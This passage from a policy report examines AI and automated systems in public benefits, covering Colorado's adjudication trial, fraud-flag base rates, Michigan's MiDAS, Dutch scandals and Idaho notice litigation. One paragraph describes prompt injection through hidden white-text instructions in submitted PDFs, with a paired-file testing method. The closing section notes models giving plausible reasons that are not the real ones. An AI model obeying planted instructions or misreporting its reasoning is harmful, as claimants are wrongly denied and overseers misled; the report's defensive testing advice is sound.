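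All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. On simple claims, it quickly confirmed that there was little to ask. On complex ones, editing the draft used up the time saved. The adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, so they were not just approving whatever it wrote, though they also had no backlog to clear. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones.

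The tool may have made adjudicators more consistent. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted drafts. Reviewers favored the other adjudicators' work when these two worked without the tool, but not when they used it. More consistency would be valuable because the outcome of a claim should not depend on who handles it. But the finding rests on two people, whom the researchers grouped together based on a survey after the trial, so it needs a larger test.

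### Why a before-and-after comparison would have misled the state

Colorado could have run a much cheaper study by comparing the AI's questions with those its staff had originally sent. The researchers also made this comparison, and reviewers preferred the unedited AI draft 54% of the time, preferred the original 31% of the time, and rated the two equal the rest of the time. With only 90 comparisons, the result is uncertain (p = 0.1), but many agencies would have bought the tool because of it, especially with eight satisfied users.

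Adjudicators in the trial's control group worked without AI, and reviewers preferred their drafts to the originals 56% of the time and the originals only 26% of the time. This improvement on past work was at least as large as the improvement seen with AI.

Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons. The adjudicators in the trial may have been more skilled than average, since the state had picked them. They had no backlog, and a new screen put the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. In a before-and-after comparison, all of these effects would have been attributed to the AI.

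An agency can easily make the same mistake with a live launch, because new software often arrives with extra training, temporary staff and attention from managers. Nevada's figures for its appeals tool appear to come from this kind of comparison, and they measure only speed. Magesh and colleagues say vendors' demonstrations also focused almost entirely on speed.

The tool might still be useful in a busy office. The researchers think new staff facing a surge of claims would probably gain a lot from AI, even though adjudicators with plenty of time may gain little, but they did not test this. They also measured only the quality of questions, and did not check whether decisions became more accurate or appeals less common. Both models were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model that Colorado could run on its own secure system. Newer models are far more capable, so the trial is better evidence of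 how to test a tool than of what current AI can do.

### Does due process require a test?

Colorado chose to test its tool, but Ho and colleagues argue that agencies have a legal duty to evaluate such tools. They argue that adopting AI in benefits programs without doing so probably violates due process. Under *Mathews*, the process a person is owed depends partly on the risk of a wrongful loss. An agency that has never measured its agent's errors does not know that risk, or whether the agent is more reliable than its officials. Ho and colleagues consider the duty implicit in *Mathews*, and think agencies have neglected it because nobody has made it explicit.

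They also argue that adopting AI without evaluation is probably "arbitrary and capricious," the standard US courts use to set aside agency actions that lack a reasoned basis. It probably conflicts with government purchasing law and policy too. The duty to evaluate could take effect through lawsuits, federal guidance and regulations, new legislation or supplier contracts.

Part of their evidence is an audit of state chatbots. They tested every chatbot they had identified, then looked separately at those that use generative AI, including the Indiana chatbot that misjudged a claimant's earnings. The simple audit exposed weaknesses in tools that had received little outside scrutiny. It also showed chatbots straying from general guidance into advice about a person's own claim, which is traditionally a job for civil servants.

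Chatbots are worth testing in advance because appeals may never correct their mistakes. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong answer about whether they qualify and they give up, they never receive a decision to appeal. Large agencies can do this testing. Ho and colleagues point to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, which has evaluated its telephone help lines while adding automated assistance to them.

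The constitutional argument is harder to accept in full. Due process protects a person who faces a loss. Someone who gets clear notice and a fair hearing before an impartial official has arguably received everything the Constitution requires, whether or not the agency tested its software. In *Mathews* itself, the Supreme Court upheld the agency's procedures even though the two sides still disagreed about the error rate. It is also unclear what remedy a court should give a claimant whom an untested agent correctly refused.

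Testing can also delay decisions for other claimants. Colorado had to take adjudicators off a backlog to run its trial. If the law required such trials only for AI, a state might keep a slow and inaccurate manual process because it would not have to test that process. Ho and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calling for benchmarks that apply to both people and software.

A weak evaluation can also protect a bad system, much as Green argues nominal human oversight does. Robodebt resumed after the Ombudsman examined it and found it lawful.

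These objections count against a general constitutional right to have an agency test its software. They have less force against a narrower rule that courts should not accept an agency's assurance that its AI is reliable unless the agency has measurements to support it. That rule fits *Mathews* well, and it puts the burden on the agency, which is the only party that can run the test because it has thousands of files and a claimant has only one.

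### What a test must add for an agent

An agency first needs correct answers to compare the agent's decisions with. Its own past decisions are a poor standard, because an agent that copied officials' mistakes would score well. Experienced reviewers should decide the test cases again without seeing the original results. At least two should decide each case, so that the agency also learns how often competent reviewers disagree.

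It should then count wrongful denials separately from wrongful grants. Suppose two agents each decide 1,000 claims, of which 800 come from eligible people.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people wrongly denied | 10 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Ineligible people wrongly paid | 40 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 5.9% | 17.4% |

The two agents have the same accuracy, but Agent B turns away four times as many eligible people. A state that fears federal penalties for SNAP payment errors has a financial reason to prefer Agent B. The agency should therefore set a limit for each kind of error before it sees any results. It should also count an award below the full amount as a partial denial.

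Rare types of case need their own samples. If one claim in 100 involves a seasonal worker with several employers, a random sample of 500 claims will contain about five such claims. Even if the agent gets all five right, its true error rate on claims of this type could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). When an agent makes no errors in a reasonably large sample of *n* cases, the upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/*n*. The agency would therefore need about 100 cases without an error to rule out an error rate above 3%, and about 300 to rule out one above 1%. It can get enough cases by collecting old files of each rare type or writing realistic new ones.

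The agency should also run the same file many times. An AI model's output usually varies by chance, so an agent may ask the employer for a departure date in one run and skip the question in the next. If the agent wrongly denies a particular claim in one run out of ten, a single test run has a 10% chance of revealing the error, ten runs have a 65% chance, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. If the outcome changes between runs, the claim should go to an official. Testers should also compare the agent's steps, since it may reach the same result after consulting different records.

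Submitted documents can contain instructions aimed at the agent. An AI model receives both its instructions and the documents as text, and it can confuse the two. An employer might add a line in white type to a PDF telling any AI system to treat a claimant's resignation as unjustified. An official would not see the line, but the agent would read it. Testers can make pairs of files that are identical except for a planted instruction, and check whether the result, the evidence the agent gathers or the records it opens differ. They should also hide instructions in scanned images, email footers and translated letters, and write some that favor the claimant and some that favor the employer.

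An agent that passes this test can still be deceived, because people will invent new wording. The agency should therefore also restrict what a deceived agent could do, for example by preventing it from changing a claimant's bank details. The agency should not treat a planted instruction as proof of fraud by the claimant, who may have used a template or an AI assistant without knowing what the file contained.

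Old files cannot show how officials and claimants will react to the agent. The agency can first run the agent on new claims without showing its output to the officials, who decide the claims as usual. It can then assign a random share of live claims to officials who work with the agent, and compare those claims with the rest through to payment and appeal. This would show whether AI helps staff who are under real pressure, which Colorado's trial left open.

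The agency will have to repeat these tests whenever the model changes, so it should keep some test cases secret from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the agent to pass them. It should also decide in advance which results would stop the launch. Robodebt's pilots showed that most people did not respond to the letters, but the department went ahead with the scheme.

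## Checking fraud flags and risk scores

An agency can learn from testing how often its software makes mistakes, but not whether a particular person committed fraud. A fraud flag is only a reason to look into a case. When fraud is rare, most of the people the software flags will be honest, even if it did well in testing.

### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Suppose a state runs a fraud detection system on 100,000 unemployment claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 900 true flags (90% of 1,000) and 4,950 false ones (5% of 99,000), so about 85% of the 5,850 people flagged are innocent. The vendor could still truthfully call the system 95% accurate, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly.

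In general, the share of flags that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *r* is the share of frauds the system catches and *f* is the share of honest claims it wrongly flags. Catching more fraud hardly changes the share of correct flags. If the system caught every fraudulent claim, 83% of the people flagged would still be innocent. Reducing false flags from 5% to 0.5% of honest claims would lower the share of flagged people who are innocent to about 35%.

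A second check also helps, provided it uses different information. Suppose officials contact the employer and the claimant about every flag, and this confirms 90% of the real frauds but only 5% of the false flags. That leaves 810 fraudulent claims and about 248 honest ones, so about three in four of the remaining flags are correct. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An official who looks at the same faulty wage record again, or just trusts the flag, adds very little.

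### How mismatched data became fraud in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let its $47 million computer system, MiDAS, make fraud findings with no official involved. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the agency laid off a third of its staff around the same time, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence," according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. It followed decision trees that the agency had supplied, so OMB's definition of AI would probably exclude it. A fully automated case went through five steps:

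1. MiDAS compared a claim with employers' wage records and flagged a discrepancy.
2. It issued a multiple-choice questionnaire, which the claimant had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper.
3. If the claimant missed the deadline or chose certain answers, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud.
4. It issued notices that demanded repayment and a penalty.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collection, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

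The software had no way to assess intent. Claimants could say they had not meant to give false information and still receive a finding of intentional fraud.

Some of the discrepancies came from the agency's own method. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged a person's earnings. It averaged them over a three-month quarter, so a worker who truthfully reported no wages after a layoff could appear to be hiding income.

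MiDAS also lacked documents that people had already sent in. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, describes records that the agency lost or corrupted when it moved data from its old mainframe. MiDAS could not read scanned letters and faxes either. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly told the agency that he had quit his job, and the agency denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS then flagged him for fraud. A judge threw out the fraud finding in April 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped the automated findings.

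The agency had other warnings. CSG, a consulting firm on the project, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But CSG also wanted a manager to approve any decision that contradicted the software, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination." Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. In September 2015 the US Labor Department told the agency that an automated system may not decide fraud. The director replied that staff had searched the rules and found no such limit, according to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

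### Notices that did not reach people

MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims, so many of the people accused no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The questionnaire did not warn them that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. Two of the notices that followed had the same title and form number, but only one explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant. Neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had lied. Gilman reports that the agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

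The penalty was two to four times the alleged overpayment. The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. MiDAS had emailed her an alert about the questionnaire. She was no longer claiming benefits and admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's messages, so the email in the system's log was evidence only that the agency had sent it.

Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and notices went to an address she had left. The state demanded about $32,700, most of it penalties, and took $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages. An agency witness said an examiner had decided her case. But the log entries for the decisive steps were marked "batch," meaning MiDAS had made the changes automatically, and they were timed within seconds of each other at night. Mendyk's case is less clear-cut than many. She accepted that she had misreported her wages but said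 it was a mistake, and she later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

Wrongly accused people lost homes to foreclosure and had vehicles repossessed, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. A state that keeps the penalties has little financial reason to look for people it has wrongly flagged.

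### What the 93% figure counts

Accounts of MiDAS give different totals because some count cases and others count people, and because the agency reviewed its findings in stages.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 53,633 | Fraud cases flagged between October 2013 and August 2015, as reported in 2016 |
| 22,427 | Cases in the review that produced the 93% figure |
| More than 40,000 | People accused of fraud, according to Gilman |
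| 62,784 | Cases in the final 2017 review, all with a fraud penalty and no appeal |
| 4,955 | Other fraud cases, which people had resolved through appeals |
| 49,910 | People whose cases the final review covered |

Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 findings in the earlier review, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). FOX 17 (2016) reported at the time that this result came from the agency's own review, and the Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) had appeared ten months earlier. Many accounts, including a federal appeals court's 2019 ruling in the *Cahoo* case, instead credit the result to the state auditor.

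In its final review, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken part, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Altogether it reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how much the investigators helped. However, the 44% reversal rate shows that an official's involvement was not enough to make the findings reliable.

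The agency said that in most of the reversals in the final review, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud, but even its overpayment findings were often unsound. Partway through its review of cases with some staff involvement, the agency traced 72% of reversals to averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

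Michigan refunded $20.8 million. In 2019 it was still looking for about 500 people it owed money (Michigan Governor's Office, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

### What the lawsuits paid

In one early lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection and review its automated fraud findings. Compensation took much longer.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who appealed on time. The agency seized his tax refund anyway in June 2015, then declared its findings "null and void" that September and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the state constitution and they have no other adequate remedy. Two of the dissenting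 judges argued that only the legislature may create such a remedy.

The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people share the money, according to their lawyers at Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, an average of less than $6,700 each. One of the lawyers told Bridge Michigan that everyone in the class would receive more than they had lost. But the class was small compared with the number of reversed findings, because the court had ruled in 2019 that people had to sue within six months of the state first taking their property.

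Cahoo and other claimants sued agency staff and contractors in federal court. In 2019 an appeals court let their due process claim proceed. It held that officials should have known they could not end benefits and seize tax refunds without first giving people a meaningful chance to respond, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). In 2023 the same court ruled for the last two agency supervisors in the case. By then the trial judge had refused to let the claimants represent a wider class. The evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had stopped drawing benefits before they were accused, and that the agency had issued notices months or years before it took their money.

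According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the appeals court held that the supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that those notices were unlawful. It did not decide whether the notices were good enough. *Goldberg* plainly protects people whose welfare payments are about to stop, but it is less certain to protect people accused by software years later. Gilman reports that two contractors settled with the claimants in 2024 for $120,000 and $60,000.

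In May 2025, a judge approved a $55 million settlement for people who said the agency that used MiDAS had also clawed back benefits without notice (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials took part in the decisions, and the harm was at least as severe. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications to examine for errors and fraud. The model treated low income and non-Dutch nationality as signs of risk. Amnesty International found in 2021 that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score, so they did not know what to check.

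The authority then applied an all-or-nothing rule. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, it could reclaim the whole benefit for the year. A family that received €9,000 but lacked a receipt for €200 could owe €9,000, so even an accurate flag about a small mistake could ruin them. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019.

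The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud, according to Gilman. Parents had to prove their innocence without knowing what evidence was missing, and they waited a long time for a hearing. One analysis Gilman cites found that people of foreign descent were about three and a half times as likely to be identified for fraud. More than 1,600 children from affected families went into foster care, although that total does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts. A parliamentary inquiry criticized officials for assuming that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised compensation, but many families had to wait for it.

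Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but parents would still have faced unexplained accusations and debts out of proportion to their mistakes.

### Why a Dutch court stopped SyRI

A year before the government resigned, the District Court of The Hague ruled against another Dutch system. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let public bodies combine 17 categories of personal data, including records on work, taxes, property, debts and benefits. A risk model searched the data for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and officials could investigate those it reported. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the law that authorized SyRI.

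The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But it held in February 2020 that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the safeguards were too weak for such a large intrusion. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the public nor the judges could check how SyRI worked. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that the system had processed their data or reported them as a risk.

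The judges were also concerned that the authorities had used SyRI in neighborhoods they considered problem areas, which created a risk that the model would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud. The court could not rule this out because it had no access to the model.

The government argued that disclosure would help fraudsters change their behavior. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact threshold that triggers a bank account check, but not for hiding every indicator from an independent examiner or never telling an innocent person about a report. The government did not appeal.

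### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to help the city decide which ones to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* examined the project in 2025. The city chose a type of model that its staff could inspect, and used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications. It excluded nationality and gender, tested for bias, and consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

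Although the model excluded nationality, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals when the city tested it on past cases. Other factors can reveal much of the same information, and past investigations reflect earlier officials' choices about whom to suspect. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, which greatly reduced the difference.

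The city then tried the corrected model on real applications in a 2023 pilot. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with more wrong flags for Dutch nationals and for women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at picking out problem applications. The city ended the project after spending about €500,000.

Amsterdam's pilot showed that a correction that works on old files may fail on new applicants. It does not prove that nobody can build a fair fraud model, because a pilot in one city involves few cases in each group. If a group contains 200 honest applicants and the true rate of false flags is 5%, the expected number of false flags is 10, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. Amsterdam was able to stop because it had compared the model with its caseworkers before relying on it, which Michigan never did.

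### Comparing errors between groups

An agency should compare how often its software wrongly flags honest people in each group. Counting how many people it flags is not enough, because some groups' claims may contain errors more often than others'. But the comparison can give two different answers, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
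| Frauds caught (90%) | 180 | 90 |
| Honest people wrongly flagged (5%) | 490 | 495 |
| Share of flagged people who are innocent | 73% | 85% |

Honest people in both groups face the same 5% risk of a false flag, but a flag is less reliable for Group B because fraud is rarer there. When fraud rates differ between groups, no system that flags honest people can make all these measures equal. If the agency changed its threshold to make flags equally reliable, honest people in one group would face a higher risk of a false flag than those in the other.

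The agency should publish both measures and give priority to the risk that honest people face, because false flags harm them. It should also compare what happens to each group after a flag, because groups flagged at the same rate can be harmed unequally if one gets a short phone call and another goes months without money.

These checks don't work if the agency knows about fraud only from past investigations. An office that investigated migrants twice as often as other people will have found more of their mistakes, and a model trained on those files will appear to confirm the office's suspicions.

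### The case for looking for fraud

Agencies still have reason to look for fraud despite these failures. Gilman, a strong critic of fraud algorithms, accepts that anti-fraud work is necessary. The $100 billion estimate of pandemic unemployment fraud was the low end of a range. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, put the upper end at $135 billion, or 15% of all benefits paid. Criminals used stolen identities and bots to file claims in several states.

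Weak fraud controls can lead to large overpayments, as they did in Michigan. During the pandemic, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reports that an audit found the state had overpaid more than $6 billion on claims it should have flagged for review. Michigan Chamber's *Advocacy News* (2021) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte estimated potentially fraudulent payments at about $8.5 billion. Within the same decade, the agency had also accused tens of thousands of people of fraud too readily.

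Gilman argues that organized criminals now commit most benefits fraud. The Deloitte estimate only partly fits this, since it attributes up to $2.8 billion to stolen identities and about twice as much to likely intentional misrepresentation, such as false statements or documents. Criminal groups can submit false documents too, so the two views may be compatible. But "likely" misrepresentation has only been flagged, not confirmed, and MiDAS misjudged intent. Such estimates justify spending money on detection, but they are not evidence against any one claimant.

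The type of suspected fraud should determine the check. If 60 new claims list the same bank account, the agency has good reason to verify the claimants' identities before paying anyone. A gap between a worker's wage report and an employer's record is much weaker evidence of fraud, because either the worker or the employer may have made a mistake.

### What to do with a flag

The US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), which is still in force, set out the main rules for unemployment insurance after MiDAS. The rules would suit most benefits. A state must independently verify a computer match before it stops or reduces benefits. It must also tell the claimant about any conflict in the evidence and give them a chance to respond. The department bans automated fraud findings because someone needs to judge credibility and intent.

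The department's follow-up guidance, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, closes several gaps that MiDAS exposed. A match in a second database does not count as verification, so the state has to ask the employer or the claimant. If neither replies and the state has only quarterly wage data, it cannot determine that it overpaid the claimant for a given week. The claimant's silence can justify stopping payments until the person responds, but it does not prove that earlier payments were wrong.

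Payments to someone already found eligible should generally continue during the inquiry. If a match on a Tuesday suggests that a claimant has started work, the state has until the end of the following week to decide. If it hasn't decided by then, it must pay. In the example of 100,000 claims, suppose each flagged person receives $300 a week and an inquiry takes four weeks. Continuing all the payments would give about $1.1 million to the 900 fraudulent claimants, though the state might recover some of the money. Stopping all the payments would withhold about $5.9 million from 4,950 honest people who may need it for rent and food.

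An agency can check a new claimant's identity before the first payment, when money is easiest to protect from theft, as long as it checks quickly and gives people whose documents do not match another way to prove who they are.

The agency must also investigate a random sample of the claims that the system did not flag. Investigating only flagged claims would reveal false positives but not the fraud that the system missed. In the example, the system leaves 94,150 claims unflagged, of which 100 are fraudulent. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain only about one of those. If it contained none, the agency could still conclude with 95% confidence that the system had missed no more than about 280 fraudulent claims. Investigators should not know which cases came from the sample, since that could affect how hard they look. The people selected have done nothing to attract suspicion, so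 the checks should be brief and not delay payment.

An AI agent could make corroboration much easier. It could ask the employer for weekly wages, read the faxes that MiDAS could not, and call a claimant who has not opened a letter. It could also do harm if instructed to build a case for the flag. The agency should instruct the agent to search equally for evidence that would clear the person, such as a layoff date or an earlier report of the same income, and to put that evidence first in the file.

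## Giving notice and reasons that can be checked

An AI agent can gather evidence in a person's favor, but the person cannot respond to a decision without knowing what the agency decided and why. Agencies often fail to explain this even without AI, as the errors in SNAP notices show. Courts have rejected several practices that left people uninformed, and an agency that uses AI agents could easily repeat them.

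### Why Idaho's notices failed

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for community care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. Each year, software sets each person's maximum budget. In 2011 the state cut some of these budgets, by as much as 42% according to the ACLU of Idaho's *class action complaint*. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says the state called the reasons "trade secrets" and would not disclose its formula. The group, which represents the adults, sued in January 2012.

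The formula was simple. The software started from a base amount, then added or subtracted money for each answer on an assessment. In an example from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), one woman's base amount was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and made further adjustments for her other needs. Anyone with the formula and her answers could check the total, which is all she would see without them.

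The court later declared that anyone may inspect and copy the formulas, software, data and training manuals behind the budgets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) allows the state to withhold only legally privileged material and details that identify other people. It did not decide whether one copyrighted assessment booklet must also be disclosed.

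Access to the formula solved only part of the problem, because it does not show why an assessor chose an answer. In 2015 a federal appeals court found Idaho's notice inadequate because it did not explain why the person's budget had fallen, even though it came with copies of the assessment form and the calculation. The state had argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

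Idaho's third attempt at a notice had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. If a relative told the assessor that a man could now dress himself, she could tick the box and reduce his budget without explanation, and he would not know whose statement to dispute. The court drafted an alternative with separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", and a space where the assessor had to explain how she had verified the change. The court did not require the state to attach the evidence to the notice, which both sides agreed was unnecessary.

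An AI agent can easily write a notice that is too vague to check, such as "We verified your income using third-party data." The household would know which record to check if the notice instead read, "Your employer reported that it paid you $812 for the week of May 4."

Notice was missing, and people whose requests for a larger budget failed did not learn why. A manager could raise a budget only if the person needed more for "health and safety," a phrase that nobody had defined. The court ordered the state to define the phrase in writing and say which documents would satisfy it.

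The formula was also unreliable. Idaho started with records for 3,512 people, many of them plainly wrong, and its software could use only 733 to build the formula. State officials estimated that the formula set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of people, but the state had never checked the actual number. The court held that this unreliability violated due process in itself, so even a clear notice would not have made the cuts lawful.

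### When a supplier owns the method

Idaho's assessors scored people with the copyrighted booklet. A person could look at the questions behind a score but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher feared lost sales and thought people might prepare their answers in advance. Applying *Mathews*, the court found that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed these concerns. It suggested disclosing only the relevant pages and ordering people to keep them confidential.

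The same dispute returned when Idaho chose the Supports Intensity Scale as a replacement. Assessors interview people about 49 items and rate the type, frequency and daily amount of support they need for each. The scale's owner, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), refused to let participants see the user's manual "under any circumstances," although it sold the manual on its website. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the state argued that people did not need the manual because its new notice would include every rating and the scoring key.

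That notice would have been much better than the one from 2011. But someone who sees a rating of 2 still cannot tell whether the assessor followed the manual's instructions for choosing between a 2 and a 3. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) quotes the court's ruling that hiding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process." Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that the judge allowed alternatives to disclosing it, such as access to an independent, trained assessor who could use the manual.

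AAIDD would not work with Idaho on those terms, and the state had to start again. It had already missed a June 2022 deadline for replacing the old formula. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge held the state in contempt for deciding on its own to delay the new system, but did not blame it for choosing AAIDD's tool. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped evaluate the options, and apparently nobody had foreseen a dispute over the manual. In November 2025, the ACLU of Idaho reported that a fair new system was still not in place.

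Disclosure therefore had a drawback, although the settlement let people keep their earlier budgets if those were higher. An agency can avoid most of this drawback by resolving the question of disclosure before it signs a contract. Lawfare recommends that contracts require suppliers to make decisions contestable, and that suppliers be unable to use trade secrets to obstruct a challenge. For an AI agent, the agency should secure the right to disclose the agent's instructions, its test results and the full record of a person's case. It rarely needs to disclose the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, because a claimant could learn almost nothing from them.

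A court can also protect a company's trade secret and forbid the government from making decisions that depend on it. Houston's school district used scores from SAS, the company that now supplies Nevada's SNAP risk scores, to decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS calculated the scores from students' test results and kept its method secret, so teachers could not verify their own scores. Correcting one teacher's data would have required recalculating the whole district's scores, which might have changed other teachers' results. In 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He wrote that if a policy of relying on secret scores violated due process, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers because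 of scores that nobody could verify.

### What other states left out

In 2016 Arkansas stopped relying on nurses' judgment to set hours of home care and began using the algorithm that its staff later could not explain. The state went wrong before it sent any individual notices, because its public notice of the new rule did not mention this change of method. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm, and a trial judge struck down the rule the following year. The litigation also uncovered a coding mistake that affected people with cerebral palsy.

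Lawfare recommends telling the public before an agency decides to automate, so that people can find faults of this kind before the system harms many people. It also recommends telling each person that an automated process played a part in their case, which OMB's rules do not require.

A federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024) that Tennessee's Medicaid program had violated enrollees' rights. Its eligibility system, which the notices depended on, had loaded wrong data and assigned people to the wrong households. The judge wrote that getting coverage should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering." If software wrongly records that a child lives with an uncle, the family can't see the mistake in a letter that says only "your household's income is too high." The letter should list whom the agency counted and what it thinks each of them earns.

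In *Chianne D. v. Weida*, Medicaid recipients in Florida argued mainly that the state's letters did not properly explain why their coverage was ending. The class action was filed in August 2023, according to Affordable Care Act Litigation's *6008 Amendments*.

### What European law requires when the method is secret

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU explained what the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that CK could not be relied on to pay. The credit agency would not fully explain the result, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

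The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. An explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data could be enough.

The Court also held that a trade secret claim does not by itself justify withholding the information. A company that makes such a claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. This process gives the person some protection, but it is slow. CK's dispute over a small phone contract went through a regulator and several courts, which would take too long for someone who needs money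 for rent.

This right covers the automated decisions in Article 22, which under the SCHUFA judgment include a score that others follow closely. It may not help someone if an official made the actual decision after reading an agent's recommendation. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover many of those cases. It applies when a public body bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

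Article 86 has gaps too. It applies only to high-risk systems, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. The person has to ask for an explanation, so someone who doesn't know about the agent may never use the right. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, which probably delays the article's practical effect. "Main elements" could mean much less than the detail the Court required for CK.

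### A fluent reason may not be the real one

The Court's requirement to explain what the agency "actually applied" is especially hard to meet with a language model. The model can write a polite, specific and legally plausible reason for almost any result. If someone asks it afterward why it refused a claim, it generates text that fits the file and the outcome, rather than looking up the calculation that produced the refusal. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help, but that reasoning may leave out something that changed the answer.

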